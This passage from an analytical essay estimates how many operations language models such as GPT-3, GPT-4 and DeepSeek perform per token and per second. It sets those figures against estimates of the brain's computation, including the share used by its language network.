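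Other researchers count half as many operations because they treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one. Desislavov and colleagues found that papers on computer vision usually do this, so they doubled those papers' figures. Chip makers count two operations, so counting two is the right choice for comparing a model with a chip's advertised speed.

A much larger discrepancy comes from counting the operations for a whole text instead of a single token. The investment firm a16z estimates that GPT-3 uses about 350 trillion FLOP for 1,024 tokens of input and output, which is 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token multiplied by 1,024. For the full 2,048 tokens, with attention included, the total is 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. This total, rounded up to 10^15, has appeared in online discussions comparing GPT-3 with the brain.

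Chart labels can add to the confusion. Desislavov and colleagues explain in their text that they count the operations needed to process 128 tokens, but they caption the charts "GFLOPs per token" (a GFLOP is a billion FLOP).

The mistake matters because 10^15 FLOP/s is also Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Someone who thinks a single token takes 10^15 FLOP, and assumes one token per second, will wrongly conclude that GPT-3 matches the brain. A token takes almost 3,000 times less computation, so GPT-3 would need roughly 10^15 FLOP/s only if it processed a 1,500-word text every second.

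The last token of a long text would take hundreds of trillions of FLOP if a program ran the whole text through the model again for each new token. Real systems avoid this by storing the lists that attention needs from earlier tokens, so that each pass handles only the new token. The user's input takes about as much arithmetic per token as the reply, so a 1,000-token question with a 50-token answer takes about 1,050 times the arithmetic of one token.

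### Mixture of experts

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter on every token. Google's T5 uses only half of its parameters on each token, because one half of the model processes the input and the other half produces the output. Brown and colleagues already had to allow for this difference when they compared the two models.

A mixture-of-experts model uses a much smaller share of its parameters for each token. It replaces the single feed-forward step in a layer with many alternatives, called experts. A small extra calculation, the router, picks a few experts for each token, typically two according to How To Scale Your Model. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and the rule of two FLOP per parameter applies only to them.

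GPT-3's dimensions can show the effect. Its attention grids hold 58 billion parameters and its feed-forward grids 116 billion. If each layer had sixteen feed-forward experts instead of one and used two at a time, the numbers would be:

- total parameters: 58 + 16 × 116 ≈ 1,900 billion
- active parameters: 58 + 2 × 116 = 290 billion

The model would be eleven times the size of GPT-3, but a token would take only 1.7 times as much arithmetic.

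Before sparse models became as popular as they are now, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) found that they combined many more parameters than dense models with far fewer total FLOP. Later work on training, such as *ÜberWeb* (2026), uses the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, to estimate computation.

Active parameters are also the better match for brain estimates based on synapse events, because those estimates leave out silent synapses. A mixture-of-experts model likewise does no arithmetic with the experts it skips, although the computer still has to hold them in memory.

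### Models with published sizes

The table below estimates operations per token as twice each model's number of active parameters, leaving out attention. Most of the sizes come from Dataku (2025), an unsigned blog that compiled them from developers' papers and a public database. The blog is a weak source for uncertain figures, but the developers of these models have published their sizes.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Source |
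|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 | Brown and colleagues |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 1.1 × 10^12 | Dataku |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 | Dataku |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^10 | Dataku |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 3.4 × 10^10 | Dataku |
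| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 4.4 × 10^10 | Dataku |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^10 | *ÜberWeb* |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^10 | *ÜberWeb* |

A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it does per token. Llama 3.1 405B and Trinity Large have almost the same number of parameters, but Llama does 31 times as much arithmetic per token because it is dense. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about a fifth of the arithmetic per token.

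Dataku's blog post describes a peak in active parameters around GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a decline since then. Its table doesn't quite fit that description, because it lists more active parameters for PaLM, which came earlier, and for Llama 3.1 405B, which came later. The drop from 405 billion to between 13 and 37 billion reflects a change of design more than a gradual trend, because developers of large open models switched from dense models to mixtures of experts.

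Total model sizes are also growing more slowly. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026) cites the consultancy Omdia's finding that the most advanced models have gained only about 5 percent in parameters per year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia's recent figures must rest partly on estimates, since several leading companies keep the sizes of their models secret.

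### GPT-4 and later closed models

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis described it as a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters, which implies 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 1.6 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Other writers repeat the active figure, or a total of 1.8 trillion parameters, but that doesn't independently support either number. Both parameter counts are close to those for the imaginary GPT-3 with sixteen experts, so the account is at least technically plausible.

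Later closed models may be smaller than GPT-4. Models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Erdil thinks the trend then reversed, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports Epoch AI's estimate of around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model. Erdil thinks both are probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

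These estimates are for total parameters, so they give only an upper limit on the operations per token. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and is dense, a token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, slightly more than in GPT-3. If it is a mixture of experts that uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, about one in eighteen, a token takes 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP.

The totals are rough. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, quotes Erdil's warning that a similar estimate of 200 billion for OpenAI's o1 could "easily be off by a factor of 2". Thompson says an entry of 2 trillion in his own table means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion if he allows the same margin as Epoch AI.

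For a closed model of 2026, outsiders have to guess both the total number of parameters and the share active for each token. The best estimate of the total might be 2 trillion, with a range of 1 to 4 trillion. The active share could be as low as the 3 percent in Trinity Large or as high as the 16 percent that SemiAnalysis's account implies for GPT-4. Each token would then take between 6 × 10^10 and 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP, a twentyfold range. The company might also use an unusual form of attention, which would affect the figure for long texts. Any hidden reasoning before the answer would add to the number of tokens.

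Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as on the number of active parameters, so knowing it would not be enough to work out a model's operations per token. A training run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a model with 280 billion active parameters from about 6 trillion tokens, or one with 28 billion from 60 trillion. The second model would need about a tenth as many operations per token.

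Analysts often don't know a model's training compute either. In a survey of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found that some developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred the computing from the models' test scores. This is a sensible way to find large training runs, but not to learn how much computing a given ability needs, because it assumes a relationship between computing and ability. Models with published sizes are therefore better evidence for the comparison with the brain, even when a closed model is more capable.

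### The falling cost of the same ability

GPT-3 took so much arithmetic per token partly because of how OpenAI divided its training compute between model size and amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a fixed amount of compute was best used to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text. Brown and colleagues followed that advice and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,500 per parameter. Training Qwen3-8B took about five times as much computing as training GPT-3, but producing each token takes 1/22 as much.

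Extra training can make up for a smaller model because quality changes slowly with size. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, and found that with plenty of training text, doubling the number of parameters cut it by only about 5 percent. A developer who halves a model's size, and with it the computing needed for each token, therefore has a fairly small drop in quality to make up through longer training, better text or an improved design.

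How much the computation per token has fallen depends on which ability is held constant. One measure is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. According to Scientific American, which drew on Stanford University's annual AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60 percent in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion had done it. If both models used all their parameters for each token, the computation per token fell by a factor of about 140 in two years, from 1.1 × 10^12 to 7.6 × 10^9 FLOP.

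The price of a model at this level fell even further, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents, a factor of nearly 300. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and what companies decide to charge, so they are only indirect evidence of how much arithmetic the models do per token. Hardware became about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year.

A 140-fold reduction at the same score on one exam doesn't mean that the small model writes or converses as well as the large one. On MMLU, the model chooses among given answers, and developers can pick training text that suits such exams. The comparison starts from the smallest model that had passed 60 percent in 2022, though someone might already have been able to build a smaller one that could pass. That threshold is also well below GPT-4's score.

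For text of GPT-4's standard, the best available comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which came close to GPT-4's performance in December 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4's release. If SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4 is right, active parameters fell from 280 billion in GPT-4 to 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3, and FLOP per token fell from 5.6 × 10^11 to 7.4 × 10^10, a factor of between seven and eight. If the GPT-4 figure is off by a factor of two either way, the reduction is between about fourfold and fifteenfold. This is much smaller than the reduction at the lower MMLU score, and it depends on a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI has never confirmed.

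Savings of this kind appeared earlier in image-recognition networks. AlexNet, from 2012, needed 1.4 billion FLOP per image and classified 56.5 percent of test images correctly. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, reached 79.1 percent with almost exactly the same amount of computing. Desislavov and colleagues found a similar pattern in early language models. A record-breaking model usually needed a great deal of computing, and within a year or two other models reached about the same score with far less.

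GPT-3's 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token is therefore, like Moravec's figure for the brain, a sufficient amount of computing rather than a minimum. DeepSeek-V3 has since produced better text with far less arithmetic, and nobody has established how little would be enough.

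## From operations per token to operations per second

GPT-3 uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so its operations per second depend on how fast it processes tokens. A person talks at three or four tokens per second. Commercial services write at fifty to several hundred tokens per second and can read thousands. At these speeds, GPT-3 would perform from about 10^12 to more than 10^15 operations per second. The bottom of that range is about a tenth of the lowest of the common brain estimates, 10^13.

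### Human pace

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a review of research on reading speed, reports that audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, 150 words per minute is 200 tokens per minute, or 3.3 per second.

People in conversation talk a little faster than that during their turns. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, analysed about 55,000 uninterrupted twelve-word runs from recorded English conversations. They measured information in bits, with less predictable words carrying more bits. They found 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second, which works out at about 196 words per minute, or 4.4 tokens per second.

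English is probably not a special case. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier research that found speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable. Bergey and DeDeo's figure is a third of this because they use the preceding conversation to help predict each word. The number of tokens can still differ, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

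Silent reading is faster than speech. Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Reading aloud averages 183. Many textbooks give 300 for silent reading, which he considers too high.

Typing is much slower. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,000 volunteers copied sentences at an average of 52 words per minute. Typing research counts every five characters, including spaces, as a word, but a real English word takes about six with its space. The average is therefore about 43 English words per minute, or roughly one token per second. This may overestimate how fast people write, because the volunteers were mostly young people interested in typing and didn't have to think of what to say.

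| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | GPT-3 at that pace (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing from a given text | 43 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^11 |
| Speech at audiobook pace | 150 | 3.3 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Unbroken conversational speech | 196 | 4.4 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 1.9 × 10^12 |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | 2.0 × 10^12 |

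At 3.3 tokens per second, GPT-3 performs about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is a ninth of the brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s and about 1/8,700 of the estimate of 10^16. Basing the token rate on a different human activity changes the result by a factor of six at most. Even at the pace of someone reading a novel, GPT-3 performs a fifth as many FLOP/s as the lowest brain estimate.

In a real conversation, a model talks for only part of the time, but it also processes what the other person says, using about as many operations per token as when it talks. If one of the two is always talking, the model handles three or four tokens per second throughout.

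People vary their pace with how predictable each word is, which an average doesn't show. They say predictable words quickly, and before a surprising word they tend to pause, stretch the previous word or say "um". Bergey and DeDeo found that more than ten percent of words carried less than half a bit, which means that the language model they used to measure predictability gave each of those words at least a 70 percent chance of coming next. An ordinary transformer does the same arithmetic for a filler word as for the most important word in the sentence, apart from the small amount that attention adds as the text gets longer. It does more computing on a difficult point mainly by producing more tokens, as reasoning models do.

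### Machine pace

At 50 tokens per second, GPT-3 would perform 1.75 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is nearly twice the lowest brain estimate, but less than a fifth of Moravec's 10^14 and about 1/570 of 10^16.

Fifty tokens per second was a realistic speed for a large model in early 2024. Erdil explained the limit in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in January of that year. He was objecting to a popular argument that AI must think many orders of magnitude faster than people, since a graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second and synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times. A tick is far too short for any useful step of a language model's work. Multiplying by one grid of parameters takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to run anywhere near its full speed. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 such multiplications, each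 of which has to wait for the one before:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

Erdil describes this as not too far from human reading speed, although it is more than nine times Brysbaert's average for non-fiction.

The limit applies to a single piece of text. A chip can work on many users' texts during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total can be much higher. With a hundred conversations at 50 tokens per second each, GPT-3 would use 1.75 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But it would be answering a hundred people, so the fair comparison would be with a hundred brains.

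Dividing a brain estimate by a model's FLOP per token gives the break-even speed, the number of tokens per second at which the model does as much arithmetic as the brain. The table gives this speed for GPT-3, GPT-4 at the unconfirmed size of 280 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters are public. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, so each token takes 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP.

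| Brain figure (operations per second) | GPT-3 (tokens per second) | GPT-4, unconfirmed size (tokens per second) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 29 | 18 | 100 |
| 10^14 | 290 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 10^15 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| 10^16 | 29,000 | 18,000 | 100,000 |

All the speeds in the top row are well above human pace. At a human pace of 3.3 tokens per second, GPT-4 would perform 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the lowest brain estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro would perform 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/31 of the lowest brain estimate and 1/31,000 of the highest.

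DeepSeek V4 Pro stays below all four brain figures even at the speed at which companies run it. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a Japanese-language page from a firm that tests AI models, gives 84 tokens per second, which implies 8.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78 tokens per second. The true FLOP/s may be somewhat higher because the model comes with an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small program predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. The arithmetic used on wrong predictions adds to the operations per second but produces no text.

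GPT-4o's computing rate could be above or below the lowest estimate for the brain. The Decoder reported that the model generates 100 to 150 tokens per second. With an estimated 200 billion parameters, it would use 4 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s if it is dense, but only 2.2 to 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s if it is as sparse as DeepSeek-V3.

The same model can also run at different speeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 65 tokens per second on the company's usual hardware. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* describes a preview service that runs it at up to 750 tokens per second on chips made by Cerebras, though nobody has independently confirmed the claims for the service. OpenAI keeps the model's size secret, but if we assume 10^11 FLOP per token, the Cerebras chips would raise its computing rate from 6.5 × 10^12 to as much as 7.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s without changing the quality of its writing. That would take it from below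 the lowest brain estimate to several times above it.

Human pace is the better choice for estimating how much computing fluent conversation takes, because the brain figures describe what a person has available while talking at three or four tokens per second. A model that generates text faster than anyone can listen is doing extra work that the person isn't. Machine pace is useful for describing how much computing a particular computer does each second.

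### Reading a prompt

A model can read much faster than it writes. It writes one token at a time, but the tokens of a prompt already exist, so the program can run many of them through each layer at once. The same arithmetic then takes much less time.

Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. That is about 67,000 tokens, or 6,700 per second. If each token takes as many operations as in GPT-3, reading at that speed requires 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. (GPT-3 itself could not accept such a long text.) In a model with GPT-3's dimensions and ordinary attention, attention would add about 45 percent, bringing the rate to 3.4 × 10^15. That is above Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 and about a third of Kurzweil's 10^16.

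A person reading the same text at 238 words per minute would need three and a half hours. In that time, a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs 1.3 × 10^19 operations. The model performs 3.4 × 10^16, including attention, which is about 370 times fewer. Even a brain running at 10^13 operations per second would perform almost four times as many as the model. The model performs more operations per second than most of the brain estimates, but because it reads the text in only ten seconds, its total is lower than any of them implies.

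The model may also get less out of the text than a careful reader, who can stop and go back, because an ordinary model processes each token of the prompt once before it begins its answer. But the example shows that comparing rates can be misleading when the model and the person take very different amounts of time, so for a fixed piece of work it is better to compare total operations.

### Reasoning models and whole tasks

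A reasoning model's visible reply may appear at a comfortable reading pace while the model generates many more hidden reasoning tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it used 23 times as many tokens at high reasoning effort as at minimal effort on a set of tests. If the same multiple applied to conversation, a model that answered at 3.3 tokens per second would process about 77 tokens per second in total. With as many operations per token as GPT-3, that would be 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is above the lowest brain estimate.

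For a task, the two totals are:

- model: tokens processed × FLOP per token
- person: seconds taken × operations per second

GPT-5.6 Sol provides a recent example. On six tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work, Cerebras measured an average of 7.7 minutes per task on OpenAI's standard service. At 65 tokens per second, that leaves time for at most 30,000 tokens, and probably fewer if some of the time went on waiting or on running other programs. With 10^11 FLOP per token, a task takes

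30,000 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^15 FLOP.

A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second would perform 6 × 10^17 in ten minutes, 200 times the model's total. A larger model that used 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per token, the top of the range estimated earlier for closed models of 2026, would reduce that ratio to 15. The ratio grows if the person needs longer than ten minutes, as people do for much professional work. An hour would make it six times as large.

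The table shows how many tokens a model could process, at 10^11 FLOP each, before it had done as much computation as a brain does in ten minutes. The last column gives the equivalent number of 30,000-token attempts.

| Brain figure (operations per second) | Operations in ten minutes | Tokens to match | Attempts to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^15 | 60,000 | 2 |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^16 | 600,000 | 20 |
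| 10^15 | 6 × 10^17 | 6 million | 200 |
| 10^16 | 6 × 10^18 | 60 million | 2,000 |

Parallel sampling can therefore reverse the result. Some systems run the same problem many times and keep the best or most common answer, and every attempt counts towards the total. With Moravec's figure for the brain, twenty-one attempts are enough for the model to use more operations than a person working for ten minutes. Failed attempts should count too, so if a model succeeds once in four tries, each success takes on average four times as much arithmetic as a single try.

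Agents, which are models that work in many steps and use other programs, can run through tokens even faster. Artificial Analysis tests models on an index that now includes projects with thousands of source files. On the June version of this index, leading models took between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro takes 19.7 minutes per task on a later version. At 84 tokens per second, that is about 100,000 output tokens, or 9.7 × 10^15 FLOP. This is about a sixtieth of what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would do in ten minutes, but over one and a half times what a brain running at 10^13 would do in the same time.

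Turning off DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning mode makes less difference to its output length than one might expect from the GPT-5 result. The model still takes 14.4 minutes at 83 tokens per second, or about 72,000 tokens, and its score on the index falls from 23 to 13. Much of the output on long tasks seems to come from carrying out the task rather than from the reasoning mode.

The figure of 100,000 tokens gives extra weight to demanding tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine sets of tests, which come to 6,252 runs with repeats. Nearly two thirds of these runs are single questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 119 million output tokens over the whole index. If that total covers every run, the simple average is only about 19,000 tokens per run.

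Input matters more than output for this kind of work. The same tests involved 13 billion input tokens, or roughly 2.1 million per run, which is about 110 times the output. If the model had processed every input token from scratch, an average run would have taken about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, not counting attention. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain would perform that many in less than three and a half minutes. At 10^14 it would need 34 minutes, and at 10^13 almost six hours.

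Much of that input was probably the same text sent again. An agent's program usually sends the model the whole record of the work so far at every step, and a service that has stored its earlier calculations can skip most of the arithmetic. Some of the tasks allow up to 500 steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record reaches half a million tokens by the end, and processing each token once at 10^11 FLOP takes 5 × 10^16 FLOP. Without stored calculations, the model would reprocess the record at every step, for a total of 125 million tokens and 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second would take about three and a half hours to do the same amount of computing. Comparing an agent with a person therefore requires knowing how much of the input the service recomputed, which can't be determined from the number of input tokens alone.

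The model uses fewer operations than a person's brain for an ordinary reply or a single attempt at a moderately long task, by all but the lowest estimates of the brain's computation. This isn't true of agents that reread a great deal or systems that try the same problem hundreds of times.

### Erdil's two comparisons

Two of Erdil's statements about the brain and language models seem to contradict each other. In his January 2024 post on clock speeds, he put the brain's computing at 10^15 FLOP/s and a forward pass at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP. Dividing the first figure by the second, he concluded that the brain's capacity would be enough to run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. In his December 2024 article on Moravec's paradox, he put the brain at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s and wrote that leading AI systems seem to use more computing than the brain for both training and inference.

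The January calculation is for one stream of text. It implies that a model running at 50 tokens per second uses 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is below the range he gave for the brain in December. If the December statement also refers to one conversation at normal speed, it contradicts his own numbers.

He doesn't give a calculation for the inference part of the December statement, but other ways of counting would make it reasonable. His example in the same article, reading 50,000 words in ten seconds, takes 7 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s at his January figure for operations per token, which is within his range for the brain. A service that runs 200 conversations at once, at 50 tokens per second each, uses 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He also equates the brain with an H100, a single Nvidia chip. By that measure, any model spread across several such chips runs on hardware with more capacity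 than a brain, even when much of that capacity is idle.

None of these figures changes the January result for a single conversation. They measure how much computing a system uses while it reads at superhuman speed or serves many users at once, or how much its chips could do if fully used. Erdil used the December comparison to argue that the brain must have better algorithms than current AI, since AI has more computing and more data but still isn't superhuman overall. Training can still support that argument, because models learn from much more data than people do and because of the computing involved, which he estimates at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for a person's first 30 years or so. But the computing a model uses to hold one conversation doesn't support it, because that is less than his estimate for the brain.

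## How much of the brain language uses

The brain estimates cover everything a brain does, including what it does during a conversation to watch the other person's face, sit upright and breathe. GPT-3 only takes in and produces text, so comparing it with the whole brain may overstate how much computing people use for language. The areas that specialise in language make up only a few percent of the brain, but GPT-3 also does things that people do with other areas, so it is hard to say what share of the brain to compare it with.

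### The size of the language network

The language network is the set of brain areas that respond specifically to language. Much of the evidence about it comes from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, which locates the network separately in each person because its exact position varies. Volunteers read sentences and lists of pronounceable made-up words while an fMRI scanner tracks their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so an area that responds more to the sentences is probably processing words and grammar.

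Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, searched the whole brain for areas that respond to language, using scans of 772 people who had done this test. Of these people, 86 had also listened to passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, some intact and some too distorted to understand, and 489 had done a hard memory task without words, remembering which squares of a grid had lit up. An area counted as selective for language if it responded to both written and spoken language, and responded more strongly to them than to the memory task.

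The language-responsive tissue in the selective areas averaged 22.1 cubic centimetres, or about 3.5 percent of the brain's grey matter, which contains most of its synapses. The five main areas, all on the left side, accounted for 15.2 cubic centimetres, and their counterparts on the right another 3.6. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) compares the network's size to that of a strawberry.

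The 3.5 percent figure is approximate. The volume varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 12.8 cubic centimetres. Dividing the average volume by the paper's average for grey matter, 942 cubic centimetres on the same standardised brain map, gives 2.3 percent. The total leaves out language-selective patches in the hippocampus and amygdala, deeper structures that the researchers examined separately. But some areas it includes might not count as selective if researchers tested them against more than one non-language task.

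Scientists can also find the network without a reading test, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*. In the last of their four studies, they found a candidate language network in all five people they scanned.

The language network's share of the brain's tissue may differ from its share of the brain's operations. An fMRI scan shows where activity differs between two tasks, but it doesn't count synapse events. Taking 3.5 percent of an estimate for the whole brain assumes that language areas perform as many operations per cubic centimetre as the rest of the grey matter. Moravec made the same kind of assumption when he scaled up from the retina by volume. If the whole brain performs 10^14 operations per second, as he estimated, the language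 network would perform 3.5 × 10^12.

### Reasoning and knowledge outside the network

*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence that the network does little besides language. The network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any other task or material in the comparison. Arithmetic, logic puzzles and computer code produce little or no response, even though code has its own vocabulary and grammar.

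Studying people with brain damage can show whether an area is necessary for a task, which scans can't do. People with aphasia have lost some or all of their ability to use language, often after a stroke. If the damage is mostly within the language areas, they can usually still do mathematics, reason and work out what other people are thinking. The language network responds weakly when healthy people judge the meaning of pictures, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for this task, because people with severe aphasia can still do it.

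Following a story or a conversation also depends on brain areas outside the language network. The network responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that it handles "chunks of maybe eight to 10 words, max". By comparison, GPT-3 can use about 1,500 words at once.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, describe the network's own understanding as shallow. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence, as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. They propose that the network works out a rough meaning from the way people use words. Other areas can then connect that meaning to knowledge about people, objects and places.

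This second step is still a hypothesis. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier findings of language activating areas for perception and movement have failed to replicate, and that others depend heavily on the task. The evidence that people can still reason after losing language is stronger, because it comes from patients as well as brain scans.

### Why the network alone may be too small a comparison

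GPT-3 stores facts about history and geography as well as grammar, and it can answer questions and do simple arithmetic. People rely on parts of the brain outside the language network for much of this. Comparing GPT-3 with the language network alone therefore counts all of the model's computing but only some of what a person would use for the same tasks.

An earlier model, GPT-2, might be a better match for the network. Casto and colleagues compare the network to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 had a good command of the patterns of language but struggled to use language to get things done. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, so it needs about 3 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 10^10 FLOP/s at a speaking pace of 3.3 tokens per second. Even on the lowest common estimate for the brain, 10^13 FLOP/s, the network's 3.5 percent share is 35 times as much. GPT-3 at the same pace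 uses 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, over three times the network's share. The match with GPT-2 is loose, though, because nobody has shown that GPT-2 can do everything the network does.

How much of the rest of the brain to include depends on the conversation. Casto and colleagues suggest that shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listening to a spouse. Explaining a tax rule also takes reasoning, and comforting a friend takes some idea of what the friend is feeling. The areas that analyse speech sounds or plan mouth movements are easier to leave out, since a text model does neither. They include Broca's area, which Fedorenko considers a motor-planning area, although many textbooks treat it as a centre of language. She says it would be just as active if she were speaking nonsense words.

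### Byrnes's and Cannell's calculations

Steven Byrnes tried to include knowledge as well as language in his 2023 post on the computing needed for human-level AI. He guessed that at least 10 percent of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, mainly stores information that a language model also has. He used brain scans and studies of brain damage to choose the areas, which include the angular gyrus. Fedorenko and colleagues no longer include the language-responsive part of the angular gyrus in the language network, partly because it also responds strongly to meaningful material that isn't language.

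Byrnes then compared the computing behind one human thought with one training step of GPT-3. He used 10^14 operations per second for the cortex and guessed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds:

10% × 10^14 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 operations.

He estimated that a forward pass and a backward pass of GPT-3 together take about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. The backward pass is the part of training that works out how to adjust the parameters. By that estimate, GPT-3 was ten times as efficient as the brain.

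His figure for GPT-3 is too low. The forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and the backward pass takes about twice that. The total is about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces the model's advantage to a factor of three.

It is debatable whether to count the backward pass. A finished model doesn't need one to produce text, but a person can learn while thinking, and the brain figure may include some of that learning. With the forward pass alone, GPT-3's advantage is between eight and nine times. A speaker also takes about 0.3 seconds to say one token, so this is equivalent to comparing 10 percent of the brain with GPT-3 at speaking pace.

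Byrnes was responding to an argument from Jacob Cannell, who wrote the forum post *Brain Efficiency*. As Byrnes understood it, Cannell thought that the brain stores its knowledge in very many synapses because this reduces the computing needed to use it. Byrnes reasoned that, if so, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but his calculation suggested that it gets less.

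Cannell replied that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas use roughly the same amount of computing. He started with 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, so 10 percent of it would perform 3 × 10^11 operations in 0.3 seconds. With 10^14, it would perform 3 × 10^12. His estimate of about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3's two passes and the corrected total of 10^12 both fall between these figures. GPT-3 uses about three times as much computing as the language areas with the lower brain figure, and about a third as much with the higher one. Byrnes and Cannell agreed on the 10 percent and the 0.3 seconds, so most of the gap between their results comes from their different figures for the whole brain.

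Cannell's reply counts only active synapses. He has estimated elsewhere that the brain's roughly 10^14 synapse operations per second are equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s in current neural networks, which also do the arithmetic for inactive connections. At that rate, 10 percent of the brain would perform 3 × 10^14 operations in 0.3 seconds, nearly 300 times GPT-3's total for the two passes. This figure would be more relevant to simulating the language areas on a graphics chip, but the count of active synapses is more suitable for comparing the work that the brain and the model actually do.

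### Three possible shares

The table divides shares of the brain estimates by the 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s that GPT-3 uses at speaking pace. A number above 1 means that share of the brain performs more operations per second than GPT-3.

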